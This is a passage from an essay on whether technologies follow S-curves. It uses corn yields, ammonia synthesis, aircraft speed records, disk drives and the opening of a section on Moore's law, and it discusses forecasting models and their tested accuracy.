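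Part of the reason is that breeders kept replacing hybrids with better ones. Farmers cannot usefully save hybrid seed, because the next generation loses much of its vigour, so they buy new seed each year and seed companies earn a steady income from improving it. Sutch describes a trial in central Iowa in 1989 and 1990 in which 41 popular hybrids from 1934 to 1989 were grown alongside an old open-pollinated variety. On average, yields rose by 1.16 bushels an acre with each later year of release.

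Breeders achieved much of this by producing plants that tolerate crowding. Modern corn needs less direct sunlight and stands up better in wind, so farmers now plant more than 30,000 seeds an acre, up from about 12,000 in their grandparents' time. Dense planting requires more nitrogen, but nitrogen is of little use to plants that fall over under the weight of the extra grain. Dense planting also meant closing up the wide rows left for horses, which farmers could do only after they bought tractors. Because these changes depended on one another, Sutch thinks it impossible to divide the credit among seed, fertiliser and machinery. The same problem applies to the 1.16 bushels a year, since the newer hybrids had the advantage of being bred for the conditions of the trial.

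Sutch emphasises nitrogen because yields of wheat, cotton, oats, barley, potatoes and tobacco turned upward in the same period, and hybrid seed like that used for corn played almost no part in most of those crops. This is good evidence that hybrids alone did not cause the upturn, but weaker evidence that nitrogen did, since tractors, pesticides and better varieties reached all these crops too. Increased nitrogen use also cannot explain the later gains in corn, because American farmers were already applying about 140 pounds an acre by the mid-1980s and apply only slightly more now, but yields have risen by more than half since then.

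Corn yield is a capability curve, and its ceiling is unknown. Since 1960 yields have grown by about two bushels an acre each year, so the percentage growth rate has dropped from nearly 4% to about 1%. This pattern fits both a logistic curve near its inflection point and a straight line with no visible ceiling. The winner of the 2023 national yield contest harvested more than 620 bushels an acre, with heavy inputs on a small area of good land. The biological ceiling must be at least that high, which is more than three times the national average, but ordinary farmers may stop finding extra yield worth paying for at a much lower level.

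### Ammonia, a process close to its limit

Air is mostly nitrogen, but plants cannot use it in that form because its atoms are bound tightly in pairs. Until the twentieth century, farmers depended on manure, on mined deposits and on crops such as clover, whose root bacteria can split the pairs. In 1909 the German chemist Fritz Haber showed that nitrogen and hydrogen combine into ammonia under high pressure over a metal catalyst:

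N₂ + 3H₂ → 2NH₃

Carl Bosch, an engineer at the chemical company BASF, turned this into an industrial process, and the first plant opened at Oppau in 1913. Ammonia plants still work in essentially the same way.

Most of the energy used to make ammonia goes into producing hydrogen. The first plants made hydrogen from coke and steam and used around 100 gigajoules per tonne of ammonia. Plants switched to natural gas, and by the 1950s good ones needed around 50 gigajoules. Larger plants with better compressors brought the figure below 40 by the 1970s, and the best today use about 28. The theoretical minimum for a plant that starts from natural gas is about 21 gigajoules, mostly because the ammonia itself retains nearly 19 gigajoules, which it would release as heat if burned.

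The best plants have thus gone from about a fifth of the maximum possible efficiency to three-quarters, which leaves room for a further improvement of only about 1.3 times. They have improved very little since the 1990s. The world average is worse because many plants are old and many in China run on coal, so some of the remaining gain would come from spreading known methods. The most likely successor technology makes hydrogen from water with electricity. It can cut carbon emissions, but it uses more energy per tonne of ammonia than a good gas plant, so it does not raise the limit on efficiency.

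Forecasters can calculate this ceiling from chemistry alone, which they could not do for population or oil. But it limits only the energy used per tonne, and output can keep growing. World ammonia output rose by about half between 1990 and 2020, while the efficiency of the best plants barely changed.

### How many people it feeds

Most of that ammonia becomes fertiliser. People need nitrogen to make protein, so Vaclav Smil, in his history of the process, *Enriching the Earth* (2001), estimated how many people depend on it by tracing the nitrogen in their food. In the 1990s synthetic fertiliser supplied about half of the nitrogen in the world's harvested crops. Crops, eaten directly or fed to animals, supplied about three-quarters of the nitrogen in people's diets, and grazing land and fish supplied the rest. Multiplying the two shares gives a little under 40% of the world's population. *How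 a century of ammonia synthesis changed the world* (Erisman et al., 2008) put the figure at 48% for 2008.

These figures measure how much of the present food supply contains synthetic nitrogen, not how many people would be alive if Haber had failed. Without synthetic ammonia, farmers would have grown more clover and beans and wasted less manure, and people would have eaten less meat, which takes much more nitrogen to produce than grain does. Catherine Badgley and colleagues argued in 2007 that cover crops could fix enough nitrogen worldwide to replace all the synthetic fertiliser then in use. The agronomist David Connor replied that they had overestimated organic yields, partly because many organic plots receive manure containing nitrogen from synthetic fertiliser, and that much of the world's cropland is too dry or too cold for an extra crop between harvests.

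Connor's objections are strong, but Smil's estimate is probably the right order of magnitude. The exact percentage matters less than it seems, because even half the share Smil calculated would be about 1.6 billion people today, as many as were alive in 1900.

### Whether either was transformative

Hybrid seed alone does not meet the definition of a transformative outcome. A 15 to 20% gain in the yield of one crop is a level effect far smaller than the industrial revolution, although Griliches estimated that the research returned at least 700% a year. The sevenfold rise in corn yields is a better candidate, but it was part of a wider change in farming that also required tractors and fertiliser. That change helped reduce the share of American workers on farms from about a fifth in 1930 to under 2%.

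Ammonia has a much stronger claim to being transformative. The agricultural revolution allowed the same land to support many more people, and Erisman and colleagues estimate that the number of people fed by a hectare of cropland rose again, from 1.9 in 1908 to 4.3 in 2008. Irrigation and new varieties of wheat and rice also contributed to this rise, and one could treat the whole episode as a late stage of the industrial revolution. Even so, perhaps two people in five rely on synthetic ammonia for their food, so it has changed how people live on the scale the definition requires.

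Synthetic fertiliser had a lasting effect on the level of output, but better ammonia plants now add almost nothing to growth. Whether the world economy needs a succession of such inventions to keep growing is a separate question. The higher level lasts only while the plants keep running, because crops need new nitrogen every year. As long as the plants run, breeders can keep developing corn that depends on synthetic nitrogen.

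The efficiency curve would have been a poor guide to any of this. The energy needed to make a tonne of ammonia fell less than fourfold in a century, an unremarkable gain by the standards of modern technology. Ammonia mattered because even the inefficient early factories removed a nitrogen shortage that had limited harvests everywhere, and farmers could use far more ammonia than anyone could make in 1913.

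## Aircraft speed, a sequence of engines that stopped

Aircraft designers switched to new kinds of engine when the old ones reached a limit, whereas chemists have found no way to make ammonia that needs less energy than the Haber process. The official airspeed record rose from 26 mph in 1906 to 2,193 mph in 1976. It has not risen since, although engineers have tested much faster engines in flight. Governments and airlines stopped paying for more speed.

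### The record from 1906 to 1976

The Fédération Aéronautique Internationale, the body that ratifies aviation records, has recognised these speeds among others:

| Year | Aircraft | Engine | Speed (mph) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1906 | Santos-Dumont 14-bis | Piston | 26 |
| 1913 | Deperdussin Monocoque | Piston | 127 |
| 1923 | Curtiss R2C-1 | Piston | 267 |
| 1934 | Macchi M.C.72 seaplane | Piston | 441 |
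| 1939 | Messerschmitt Me 209 | Piston | 469 |
| 1945 | Gloster Meteor | Jet | 606 |
| 1955 | F-100C Super Sabre | Jet | 822 |
| 1956 | Fairey Delta 2 | Jet | 1,132 |
| 1962 | Mikoyan-Gurevich Ye-166 | Jet | 1,666 |
| 1965 | Lockheed YF-12A | Jet | 2,070 |
| 1976 | Lockheed SR-71 | Jet | 2,193 |

According to AI Impacts' *Historic trends in flight airspeed records*, the record rose by an average of 16 mph a year until 1955 and by 129 mph a year from then until 1965. The Fairey Delta 2 alone raised it by 19 years' worth of progress at the old rate. After 1965 the record rose only once more, when one Lockheed design beat a closely related one by 6%.

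The speed record took fifty years to reach half its final level and only nine more to cover nearly all the rest, whereas the two halves of a logistic curve are mirror images. A forecaster checking for saturation in 1965 would have seen growth speeding up, because the record's percentage growth rate over the previous decade was more than double its average from 1920 to 1955. If that decade's pace had continued, the record would have reached 17,400 mph, about the speed of a satellite in low orbit, in the late 1980s.

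### What limited each engine

The power an aircraft needs to overcome drag rises with roughly the cube of its speed, so doubling the speed takes about eight times the power. Piston engines improved enough to keep up for three decades, but when a propeller's tips pass the speed of sound, about 760 mph near the ground, shock waves form on the blades, increasing drag and reducing thrust. The tips move forward with the aircraft as they rotate, and their total speed is the hypotenuse of a right-angled triangle whose other sides are the forward and rotational speeds. At the Me 209's 469 mph, the tips can rotate at no more than about 600 mph before they reach the speed of sound. At a forward speed of 600 mph, they can rotate at only about 470 mph. The fastest piston aircraft in level flight, a modified P-51 Mustang, reached 532 mph in 2017, only 13% faster than the Me 209 had flown 78 years earlier.

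A jet engine has no propeller. It compresses incoming air, burns fuel in it and expels the hot gas through a turbine, which drives the compressor. Jets soon met another obstacle at Mach 1, the speed of sound, where shock waves form around the whole aircraft. Robert Ayres's *The Industry-Technology Life Cycle* (1987) gives this as an example of a barrier that engineers did not foresee. They had expected speed to rise more or less smoothly with engine power, but the power required climbs steeply near Mach 1. Thin swept wings and afterburners, which burn extra fuel behind the turbine, got jets past Mach 1, and the speed record then rose faster than ever.

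Heat was the next limit. Air that a fast aircraft brings to a stop, at its nose or in its engine intakes, warms up to

T₀ = T·(1 + 0.2·M²)

where T is the temperature of the surrounding air in kelvin and M is the Mach number. High in the atmosphere T is about 217 K, or −56 °C, which gives these values:

| Speed | Typical aircraft | Temperature of the stopped air |
|---|---|---|
| Mach 0.85 | Modern airliner | −25 °C |
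| Mach 2.04 | Concorde | 124 °C |
| Mach 3.3 | SR-71 | 415 °C |
| Mach 5 | Hypersonic vehicle | about 1,000 °C |

Concorde had an aluminium structure, which weakens when hot, so its operators kept the nose below 127 °C. Lockheed built the SR-71 mainly of titanium, which tolerates more heat, but its engines could not take in air hotter than 427 °C. Turbine blades fail above a certain temperature, so the hotter the incoming air, the less fuel the engine can burn and the less thrust it gives.

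A ramjet avoids this problem because it has no turbine. The aircraft's speed compresses the air, so the aircraft needs another engine to get moving. At high speed the SR-71's engines worked partly in this way, sending some of the air around the turbine directly to the afterburner. Astral Codex Ten puts the limit of ramjets at about 3,500 km/h, which is close to the SR-71's official record, but the uncrewed Lockheed X-7 reached 2,881 mph (about 4,600 km/h) on ramjet power in the 1950s. In 2004 NASA's uncrewed X-43A reached 6,755 mph (about 10,900 km/h) with a scramjet, a ramjet that burns fuel in a supersonic airflow. Air-breathing engines can therefore reach at least three times the SR-71's record.

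### Other ways to measure speed

The official record excludes spacecraft and rocket planes launched from other aircraft. Rockets carry their own oxygen, so hot intake air doesn't limit them. The X-15, launched from a B-52, reached 4,519 mph in 1967. Yuri Gagarin had already orbited the Earth at about 17,000 mph in 1961, and the crew of Apollo 10 returned from the Moon in 1969 at nearly 25,000 mph. No crew since has gone much faster. A curve of the fastest human travel therefore levels off at about eleven times the official record.

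Adding uncrewed probes changes the curve again. The Technium reproduces a chart by George Whitesides, then head of the spaceflight company Virgin Galactic, in which the top speed of vehicles climbs steadily for two centuries and then stays flat for several decades. Whitesides noted that if tenfold increases resumed, a vehicle would reach the speed of light by 2060. NASA's Parker Solar Probe has since passed 400,000 mph by falling towards the Sun, so even that plateau depends on whether one counts speed gained from gravity. Airliners have the flattest curve, since they reached about 575 mph around 1960 and have stayed there.

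### Envelope curves

Forecasters in the 1960s knew that individual technologies saturate, and they had a method meant to deal with this, the envelope curve, which shows the best performance available at each date from any technology. Hetman (1977) explained how to draw one in *Methods of Technological Forecasting*, a report for NATO's aerospace research group. The forecaster plots an S-curve for each technology that does a given job, draws a smooth line touching the top of each, and extends the line. Hetman thought the method's main advantage was that it avoids the saturation that appears in forecasts of a single technology. Its users assume that a successor will arrive on schedule, but they don't need to know what it will be.

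Speed was a standard example. Hetman's chart runs from express trains through piston aircraft, jets and chemical rockets to nuclear rockets and interstellar spacecraft that nobody had built. But a rocket that puts a satellite into orbit doesn't replace an airliner, so a line through both is little help in predicting how fast people will cross the Atlantic.

The rocket engineer G. Harry Stine took the method to its extreme in 1961, in *How to Think a Science Fiction Story*. He noticed that speed curved upward even on a logarithmic scale, a hyperbolic pattern that von Foerster and colleagues had found in world population a year earlier. Stine concluded that crewed vehicles would reach "near-infinite speeds" by 1982, though he had no idea how. He also concluded from other curves that people born after 2000 would live for ever, barring accidents, and that by 1981 one person would control as much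 energy as the Sun produces. Physicists had known since 1905 that nothing can travel faster than light, which ruled out the speed forecast.

More sober forecasters also had reasons to distrust predicted ceilings. Clauser (1967), in *Conservatives*, complained that engineers overwhelmed by immediate problems "conjure up visions of a natural barrier" and wrongly predict that progress will flatten. A text from the Hudson Institute, a think tank where Ayres worked in the 1960s, makes the similar point that journalists using simple extrapolation have often predicted better than skilled scientists and engineers. The record up to 1965 supported them, since aircraft had passed every supposed barrier, but by the time Clauser wrote, the rise in aircraft speed was almost over.

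Hetman also reproduced two forecasts of the speed of American combat aircraft, one exponential and the other a logistic curve with its ceiling at the orbital speed of 17,400 mph. Both predicted speeds far above those of any combat aircraft built since. The logistic ceiling had a sound physical basis, because an aircraft that reaches orbital speed no longer needs wings to stay up. The forecast failed because the highest speed anyone wanted from a combat aircraft turned out to be about an eighth of orbital speed. The F-35, the main American fighter in production today, has a top speed of Mach 1.6, slower than the F-104 that set the speed record in 1958.

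Hetman already had doubts about envelope curves. He expected the envelope itself to bend into a logistic eventually, and he noted that advocates had repeated the same examples for a decade. Ayres had defended the method in print, but by *Turning point* (2006) he no longer took it for granted that exponential economic growth would last until 2100.

### Why nobody paid for more speed

Military demand had driven most of the later records, and it faded first. Invention & Technology's *The Closing of the Aviation Frontier* describes how the US Air Force began planning a replacement for its subsonic B-52 bomber in 1954 and 1955. The new bomber was to enter service between 1965 and 1975 and later be replaced by something more advanced. The plans led to the Mach 3 XB-70, but President Kennedy cancelled its production in 1961. By then, ballistic missiles could reach Moscow in half an hour, and Soviet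 air defences had shot down a high-flying American U-2 spy plane the year before. The XB-70 flew only as a prototype, and the Air Force still flies the B-52.

The SR-71, a spy plane, lasted longer because no missile ever hit one. But satellites could photograph the same places without risking a pilot or refuelling in the air, and the Air Force retired the SR-71 in 1989, then briefly brought it back in the 1990s. *Slowdown* (Ammous, 2017) points out that no aircraft then in operation could match the speed records of four decades earlier.

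Airlines had expected to follow the military to higher speeds. Around 1960, industry planners thought long-distance flying would be supersonic within ten years, and in the 1970s an article in Aerospace magazine anticipated hydrogen-fuelled transports at three times the speed of Concorde. Britain and France developed Concorde at public expense, and it entered service in January 1976, six months before the SR-71 set its record. It cruised at about 1,350 mph, but Ayres reports that it used several times as much fuel per passenger-kilometre as its subsonic rivals and lost money despite high fares and large subsidies. British Airways later earned an operating profit from it, but did not have to recover the development cost. Only 14 Concordes entered airline service, and the last flew in 2003.

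Until then, faster aircraft had been more profitable because they could make more trips. Rosenberg and Thompson, in *Technological Change and Productivity Growth in the Air Transport Industry*, measured an airliner's productivity as its speed multiplied by its number of seats. They found that productivity rose enough with each successive aircraft to reduce the operating cost per passenger-mile. After 1970, manufacturers raised productivity by adding seats. A Boeing 747 with 350 seats flying at 575 mph produces about 200,000 seat-miles an hour. Concorde, with 100 seats, produced about 135,000 and used far more fuel per passenger.

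Noise was a further problem, because an aircraft flying faster than sound trails a cone of shock waves, which people on the ground hear as a boom along the entire route. According to Greenberg Traurig's *FAA Proposes New Framework for Supersonic Overland Flight* (2026), the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) banned civil supersonic flight over the country in 1973 to protect communities and property. The ban cut Concorde's makers off from most of the American market, where they might have spread their costs over many more aircraft. But supersonic flight over the oceans stayed legal, and no airline bought a successor for those routes, so fuel cost was probably the tighter limit.

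Engineers could calculate the temperature limits of particular materials and engines in advance. The limit on demand was much harder to foresee, because it depended on fuel prices, noise rules, and how many passengers would pay to save three or four hours. It also depended on alternatives such as satellites, which did the SR-71's reconnaissance job.

### Supersonic and hypersonic projects in 2025 and 2026

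A demand ceiling can move. In January 2025 the American company Boom Supersonic flew its small XB-1 demonstrator faster than sound. That June, President Trump ordered the FAA to repeal the 1973 ban on overland supersonic flight, as FLYING's *Trump Orders End to Ban on Overland Supersonic Flight* (2025) reported. The FAA proposed a replacement in July 2026. According to DLA Piper's *Proposed FAA rule would allow civil supersonic flight* (2026), operators would need approval and would have to keep the boom's pressure at ground level below 0.11 pounds per square foot, compared with nearly 2 for Concorde. The old rule was still in force in late August (DLA Piper, later note, 2026), and Trump's order requires final noise standards by June 2027.

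Aircraft could meet the limit in two ways. When an aircraft flies slightly above Mach 1 at high altitude, the warmer air below bends its shock waves upward before they reach the ground. The XB-1 used this effect. NASA's experimental X-59 instead has a long, thin shape that keeps the shock waves from merging and softens the boom to a "thump". AIN's *FAA Proposes Noise Rule for Supersonic Flight Over Land* (2026) includes a picture of the X-59 on a test flight in March 2026.

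The FAA suggests that supersonic flights could cut travel times by half or more, perhaps within the next decade. That is optimistic for flights over land. An aircraft must fly at Mach 1.7 to halve the cruising time of a Mach 0.85 airliner, but bending the shock waves away from the ground works only up to about Mach 1.3, which saves about a third of that time. Nobody has yet flown a quiet aircraft of airliner size at Mach 1.7. Boom plans to fly its Overture airliner, with 64 to 80 seats, at that speed over the oceans, where noise matters less. The new rule would not address fuel use.

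Hypersonic projects, at Mach 5 and above, have mainly military customers. Stratolaunch, an American company, flew its uncrewed, rocket-powered Talon-A2 past Mach 5 in December 2024 and March 2025 and landed it on a runway both times. Hermeus, another American company, flew its first uncrewed jet in May 2025 and hopes a later version will beat the SR-71's speed.

### Air travel after speed stopped rising

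Airlines carried about 100 million passengers in 1960, when airliners reached their present speed. They carried about 310 million in 1970 and about 4.5 billion in 2019. World population roughly doubled between 1970 and 2019, so flights per person rose about sevenfold. In the United States, the average inflation-adjusted fare per mile fell by roughly half between the late 1970s and the 2010s.

Flying became cheaper partly because the United States deregulated its airlines in 1978 and partly because aircraft became bigger and fuller and had better engines. The IPCC's *Aviation and the Global Atmosphere* estimates that the fuel efficiency of new aircraft improves by 1 to 2% a year, which over forty years cuts the fuel needed for a given trip by between a third and a half. Passengers saved little time, and Ammous finds that scheduled flights now take longer than they used to.

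Air travel alone does not meet the definition of a transformative outcome used here, because most people in the world do not fly in a given year. It has still changed where people can work, study and take holidays, and how they keep in touch with relatives. Air traffic has risen more than fortyfold since 1960 even though airliners have not become faster, so a forecaster at that time would have been wrong to infer from the plateau in speed that flying would have little further effect.

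## Disk drives, and whether performance really follows an S-curve

Aircraft engineers replaced one type of engine with another as each neared its limit. Management writers have drawn a general theory from histories like this: the performance of any technology follows an S-curve, and a firm can use the curve to decide when to switch to a successor. Researchers tested the theory in detail on disk drives, which store data magnetically on spinning disks, and later on lamps, printers, batteries and a century of patents.

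### Foster's theory

Richard Foster, a director of the consulting firm McKinsey, set out the S-curve theory in *Innovation: The Attacker's Advantage* (1986). He plotted a technology's performance against the total effort, usually money, spent on improving it. Early spending improves performance only a little because engineers are still learning what works. Later spending improves it much more, until the technology approaches its physical limit and each extra dollar brings a smaller gain. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare list pocket watches and artificial hearts among the book's examples.

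The slope of this curve is the return on research. Foster advised firms to estimate the limit, watch for the slope to fall, and then switch to a technology with a higher limit before a rival did. One of his cases was the cord that reinforces car tyres. DuPont kept improving its nylon cord while a smaller rival, Celanese, worked on polyester, which had more room to improve. Celanese took most of the market. Foster thought newcomers usually had the advantage when technologies changed, because established firms have staff, factories and customers tied to the old one.

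Foster's S-curve describes capability, so a manager has to estimate its ceiling from physics or from the data. Foster's advice is useful only if that estimate is roughly right, or if falling returns on research reliably indicate that the limit is near.

### Heads and disks

In a two-part 1992 paper, *Exploring the Limits of the Technology S-Curve*, Clayton Christensen of Harvard Business School tested whether disk drive performance follows an S-curve. Disk drives suited the test because the industry changed quickly and a trade publication, Disk/Trend Report, listed the specifications of the models each firm sold. IBM's first drive, developed between 1952 and 1956, was the size of a large refrigerator and stored 5 megabytes on fifty 24-inch disks, as Christensen recounts in *The Innovator's Dilemma* (2012). Later engineers improved on it both by making better components and by redesigning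 the whole drive, and Christensen studied each approach in a separate part of the paper.

The main measure of a component's performance was areal density, the number of bits that fit on a square inch of disk. It depends heavily on the head, a tiny electromagnet that writes and reads the bits while flying just above the disk. Until the late 1970s manufacturers ground heads from blocks of ferrite, a magnetic ceramic, and there was a limit to how finely they could grind it. In 1979, after more than a decade of development, IBM began selling drives with thin-film heads, which it built up in layers by the photographic process that chipmakers use. Manufacturers also replaced the disk's coating of iron-oxide particles with a thin film of metal.

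Christensen found that these components followed S-curves across the industry, but that different firms reached the flat part at very different densities. IBM moved to thin-film heads early, while Hitachi and Fujitsu kept refining ferrite heads and reached far higher densities with them than IBM had when it gave them up. As a result, drives with old and new heads competed for years.

One reason for the difference is that a forecast of maturity can cause the flattening it predicts. Engineers who believe that ferrite is near its limit move to thin film, ferrite stops improving at their firm, and the firm's data appear to confirm the forecast. The data would look the same whether ferrite had reached its limit or the firm had just stopped working on it. A component's limit also depends on the parts around it. A ferrite head can write more densely if it flies closer to a smoother disk, or if better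 electronics can detect a weaker signal, so improvements elsewhere in the drive kept raising ferrite's limit.

Firms that switched quickly to new components gained no strategic advantage over firms that kept improving the old ones. Established manufacturers led newcomers in both developing and using the new components. These findings are the opposite of what Foster's theory predicts, though they come from a single industry.

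In work on start-up strategy, Gans, Kearney and colleagues also treat the S-curve as partly a product of decisions. In their model, the curve represents a range of possible outcomes, and a technology's path depends on how the founder divides effort between exploring alternatives and exploiting what already works.

### Smaller drives

Newcomers did win when the design of the whole drive changed. In the late 1970s the standard mainframe drive used 14-inch disks, and mainframe manufacturers wanted drives that held 300 to 400 megabytes. Several new firms introduced 8-inch drives that held 10 to 40 megabytes, too little for mainframes but enough for minicomputers. The capacity of 8-inch drives then rose by more than 40% a year, and by the mid-1980s they were good enough for mainframes and cheaper per megabyte than 14-inch drives. Two-thirds of the firms that made 14-inch drives never sold an 8-inch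 model.

The same thing happened with 5.25-inch drives, which were meant for desktop computers. In 1981 a typical one held 10 megabytes at $200 per megabyte, compared with 60 megabytes at $50 per megabyte for an 8-inch drive. But it weighed 6 pounds instead of 21 and cost $2,000 in total instead of $3,000. Buyers who needed a small, cheap drive preferred it, although it was worse on every measure that minicomputer manufacturers cared about.

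Foster's chart would not have warned the incumbents, because the 14-inch drive's curve had not flattened when the drive began to lose customers. On a chart of capacity, the 8-inch drive looked inferior. Christensen argued that the new design had started in a different market, where customers judged it by different measures, and moved into the old market once its capacity had caught up.

He later developed this idea into the theory of disruptive innovation, which many managers now apply to all kinds of industries. MIT Sloan Management Review's *How Useful Is the Theory of Disruptive Innovation?* points out that his original research was mainly on disk drives of the 1970s and 1980s, and that the few quantitative tests since then have not confirmed the theory. The disk drive case is good evidence that a technology can lose its market before its performance levels off, but weak evidence about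 how often that happens.

### Disk storage since 1992

Density did not follow a single S-curve after Christensen's study. In the 1990s, new heads that could sense much weaker magnetic fields raised its growth to about 60% a year. Mark Kryder, chief technology officer of the drive manufacturer Seagate, said in 2005 that density had risen a thousandfold every 10.5 years. In 2009 Kryder projected that, if density grew 40% a year, a small two-disk drive would hold about 40 terabytes by 2020 and cost $40. The largest drives of that size in 2020 held about 5 terabytes and used more disks. Growth had slowed because the magnetic grains on a disk had become so small that ordinary heat could flip them. Seagate turned to a material that is harder to magnetize, and used a laser to make it easier to magnetize for an instant during writing. It began shipping these drives in volume in 2024. The largest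 full-size drives grew from 6 terabytes in 2013 to 36 in 2025, a sixfold gain, compared with more than a thousandfold at the rate Kryder described in 2005. Flash memory chips have replaced disks in most laptops, but in 2026 disks still hold most of the data in large data centres because they cost much less per terabyte.

### Steps instead of a smooth curve

Ashish Sood and Gerard Tellis looked beyond disk drives in *Technological Evolution and Radical Innovation* (2005). They tracked 14 technologies in four markets and did not find that each followed a single S-curve. Performance typically stayed flat for a long time, jumped, and then went flat again. Rival technologies sometimes overtook each other more than once. For example, liquid crystal displays first passed the older cathode ray tubes in resolution in 1996, lost the lead for a few years, and took it back for good in 2001.

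They then worked with two statisticians to turn the pattern into a forecasting model. *Predicting the Path of Technological Innovation* (Sood, James and colleagues, 2012) uses a total of 804 years of data on 25 technologies in six markets: outdoor lighting, computer storage, screens, printers, data transmission and car batteries. It tracks each technology on one measure, such as lumens of light per watt or watt-hours per kilogram of battery, using the best product on sale each year.

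Their model, Step And Wait, predicts the size of the next improvement and the time until it comes. It combines a technology's own record with the record of the others. If one ignores the model's adjustments for factors such as the number of competing technologies, its forecast of the next step reduces to

next step = w·(own average step) + (1 − w)·(average step of all technologies), with w = n/(n + c)

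Here n is the number of steps the technology has taken and c is a constant estimated from the data. A new technology has n = 0, so its forecast depends entirely on data from the other technologies, and its own history gets more weight with each step. The forecast of the waiting time works the same way.

Sood and colleagues withheld the last five years of data for each technology, up to 2009, and used each model to predict them. The table gives the median error in natural logarithms, where 0.20 means that a typical forecast was off by a factor of 1.22. The last column gives the errors when the models also accounted for when each technology arrived, how many rivals it had and how it had progressed before.

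| Model | Shape | Median error | Equivalent factor | Median error with extra data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step And Wait | Steps | 0.20 | 1.22 | 0.13 |
| No change | Flat line | 0.24 | 1.27 | – |
| Logistic | S-curve | 0.27 | 1.31 | 0.31 |
| Bass | S-curve | 0.28 | 1.32 | 0.56 |
| Gompertz | S-curve | 0.31 | 1.36 | 0.32 |
| Exponential | No ceiling | 0.45 | 1.57 | 0.30 |

A forecast of no change for five years was more accurate than all three S-curves and exponential growth, which did worst until the models had the extra data. Step And Wait was modestly more accurate than the no-change forecast, but its inventors designed the comparison. When Sood and colleagues expressed the errors as percentages of the level reached, Step And Wait with the extra data only tied with the logistic, Gompertz and exponential models.

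The short test period also favoured a flat line. For 11 of the 25 technologies, the model's average wait between improvements was more than five years, longer than the whole test. For the ordinary incandescent bulb it was almost 20 years. A curve can do worse than a flat line over five years and still describe the shape of fifty years quite well. A short test can also coincide with very rapid progress. LED lighting improved so quickly during the test that every model Sood and colleagues compared technology by technology missed its performance by a factor of at least three.

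Sood and colleagues also rejected the idea that a single exponential law applies to all technologies. Magnetic storage density took 28 months on average to double over the whole period, about twice as long as Kryder's figure implies. Only optical fibre and wireless transmission improved at close to the pace of Moore's law, the rule of thumb that chip density doubles every 18 months to two years.

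### The patent evidence

The best case for S-curves comes from patents. Andersen (1999), in *The hunt for S-shaped growth paths in technological innovation*, sorted US patents granted between 1890 and 1990 into 56 fields, from distillation to aircraft. For each field, Andersen tracked the stock of patents from 1920 to 1990, with each patent counting fully when new and then losing a thirtieth of its value each year.

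A period of growth began at a low point and ended when the stock fell for two years in a row. Andersen found 172 such periods and kept the 140 that had at least five yearly figures. To each she fitted a logistic curve that starts from the level already reached,

P(t) = C / (1 + e^(−(a + b·(t − t₀)))) + K

where P is the stock of patents, K is the starting level, C is the height of the rise above it, t₀ is the first year of data, and a and b set the curve's timing and steepness. The fit had to explain more than 94% of the variation, and the last figure had to lie at least 60% of the way up the curve, to rule out simple exponential growth. Some 106 of the 140 periods passed, and 72 of those got more than 90% of the way to their estimated ceiling before they ended. The rises lasted anywhere from a few years to more than fifty.

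Andersen's results seem to contradict Sood and Tellis, but the method makes an S-shape very likely. A period that runs from a low point to a peak has to start and finish slowly, because growth is near zero at both ends. A logistic curve fitted to the rising half of a sine wave would explain over 99% of the variation and meet all of Andersen's conditions, even though a sine wave turns down again and has no lasting ceiling. Some of the fits also use very little data. The fit for coal and petroleum products from 1956 to 1960 has four adjustable parameters and only five yearly figures, so its near-perfect match is almost no evidence of an S-curve.

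The patent stock can also level off while invention continues at a steady rate. If inventors in a field obtained 100 patents every year for ever, the stock would climb to 1,550 and stay there, because old patents would lose value as fast as new ones arrived. In semiconductors, Andersen's curve is about 96% of the way to its ceiling by 1981, yet the number of transistors on a chip kept doubling for decades. The study shows that patenting in a field comes in bursts of very uneven length, but it did not measure how well the technologies performed.

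### Effort, time and measurement

None of these wider tests examined Foster's theory as he stated it. He put effort on the horizontal axis, whereas Sood and colleagues had no data on research spending and used calendar time, as Andersen did. Plotting performance against time can give a quite different shape from plotting it against effort. Suppose performance rises with the square root of total effort, so that doubling performance takes four times the effort. Returns to effort then diminish from the start, but if total effort grows by 20% a year, performance grows by a steady 9.5% a year and never levels off over time. Performance can also level off over time without nearing a technical limit, if every dollar buys the same improvement but the money runs out. Something close to this happened to aircraft speed.

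The choice of measure can also create or remove a ceiling. By definition, no lamp can give more than 683 lumens per watt, and the maximum for white light is considerably lower, so a chart of lighting efficiency must flatten eventually. The price of a lamp has no such fixed limit. Sood and colleagues tracked the resolution of screens, but liquid crystals attracted buyers largely because they were thin. Recording the best product on sale each year also creates some of the steps in the curve. The recorded performance cannot fall, and it stays flat until a firm launches something better, even if engineers are making steady progress in the laboratory. Plateaus of one or two years may only reflect the gap between product launches, though this could hardly explain the incandescent bulb's two decades.

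The samples also leave out most failures. Sood and colleagues included only technologies that reached the market. Technologies that stalled in the laboratory would add many short, flat histories with no rapid phase. Technologies that are still improving fast are hard to count as evidence against S-curves, because a defender can always say they will slow down later. Andersen excluded these cases by requiring a curve to be 60% complete, so the resulting sample cannot show how common they are.

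### How strong the claim is

The claim that all technologies follow S-curves is weak if it means that performance traces a smooth logistic path that a forecaster can extend. Disk density grew faster in the 1990s, when a logistic would have slowed down, and in the 2012 contest a flat line gave better forecasts than a logistic. *Application of S-Shaped Curves*, a review of the logistic's uses, observes that it has stayed popular despite much criticism and its failure in long-term forecasting. There is good support for the more modest claim that work on one technique, judged by one measure, usually brings diminishing returns in the end. Christensen's ferrite heads and the Haber process are both examples.

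The modest claim is little help in predicting dates. A technology that hasn't improved for five years may have reached its ceiling or may be between steps, and long pauses were common among technologies that later improved again. A known physical limit, like the one for ammonia, can show whether a technique has reached its ceiling, but only for that technique. The disk industry got past several such limits by changing the head, the coating or the way data was written.

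## Computer chips and exponential growth built from saturating technologies

Chipmakers, like the makers of disk drives, have repeatedly reached the limit of one technique and moved on to another. As a result, the number of transistors on a leading chip has grown at an almost steady exponential rate since 1971, doubling about every two years, even though nearly every method engineers used along the way has slowed or stopped.

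### What Moore's law counts

A chip, or integrated circuit, is a piece of silicon carrying many electronic components, mostly transistors, which act as tiny switches. In *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits* (1965), Gordon Moore, then head of research at the chipmaker Fairchild Semiconductor, observed that the number of components per chip was doubling every year. He plotted the number that gave the lowest cost per component at each date. Adding components to a chip spreads the cost of making and packaging it over more of them, but also raises the chance that a defect ruins the whole chip, so the cost per component falls at first and then rises.

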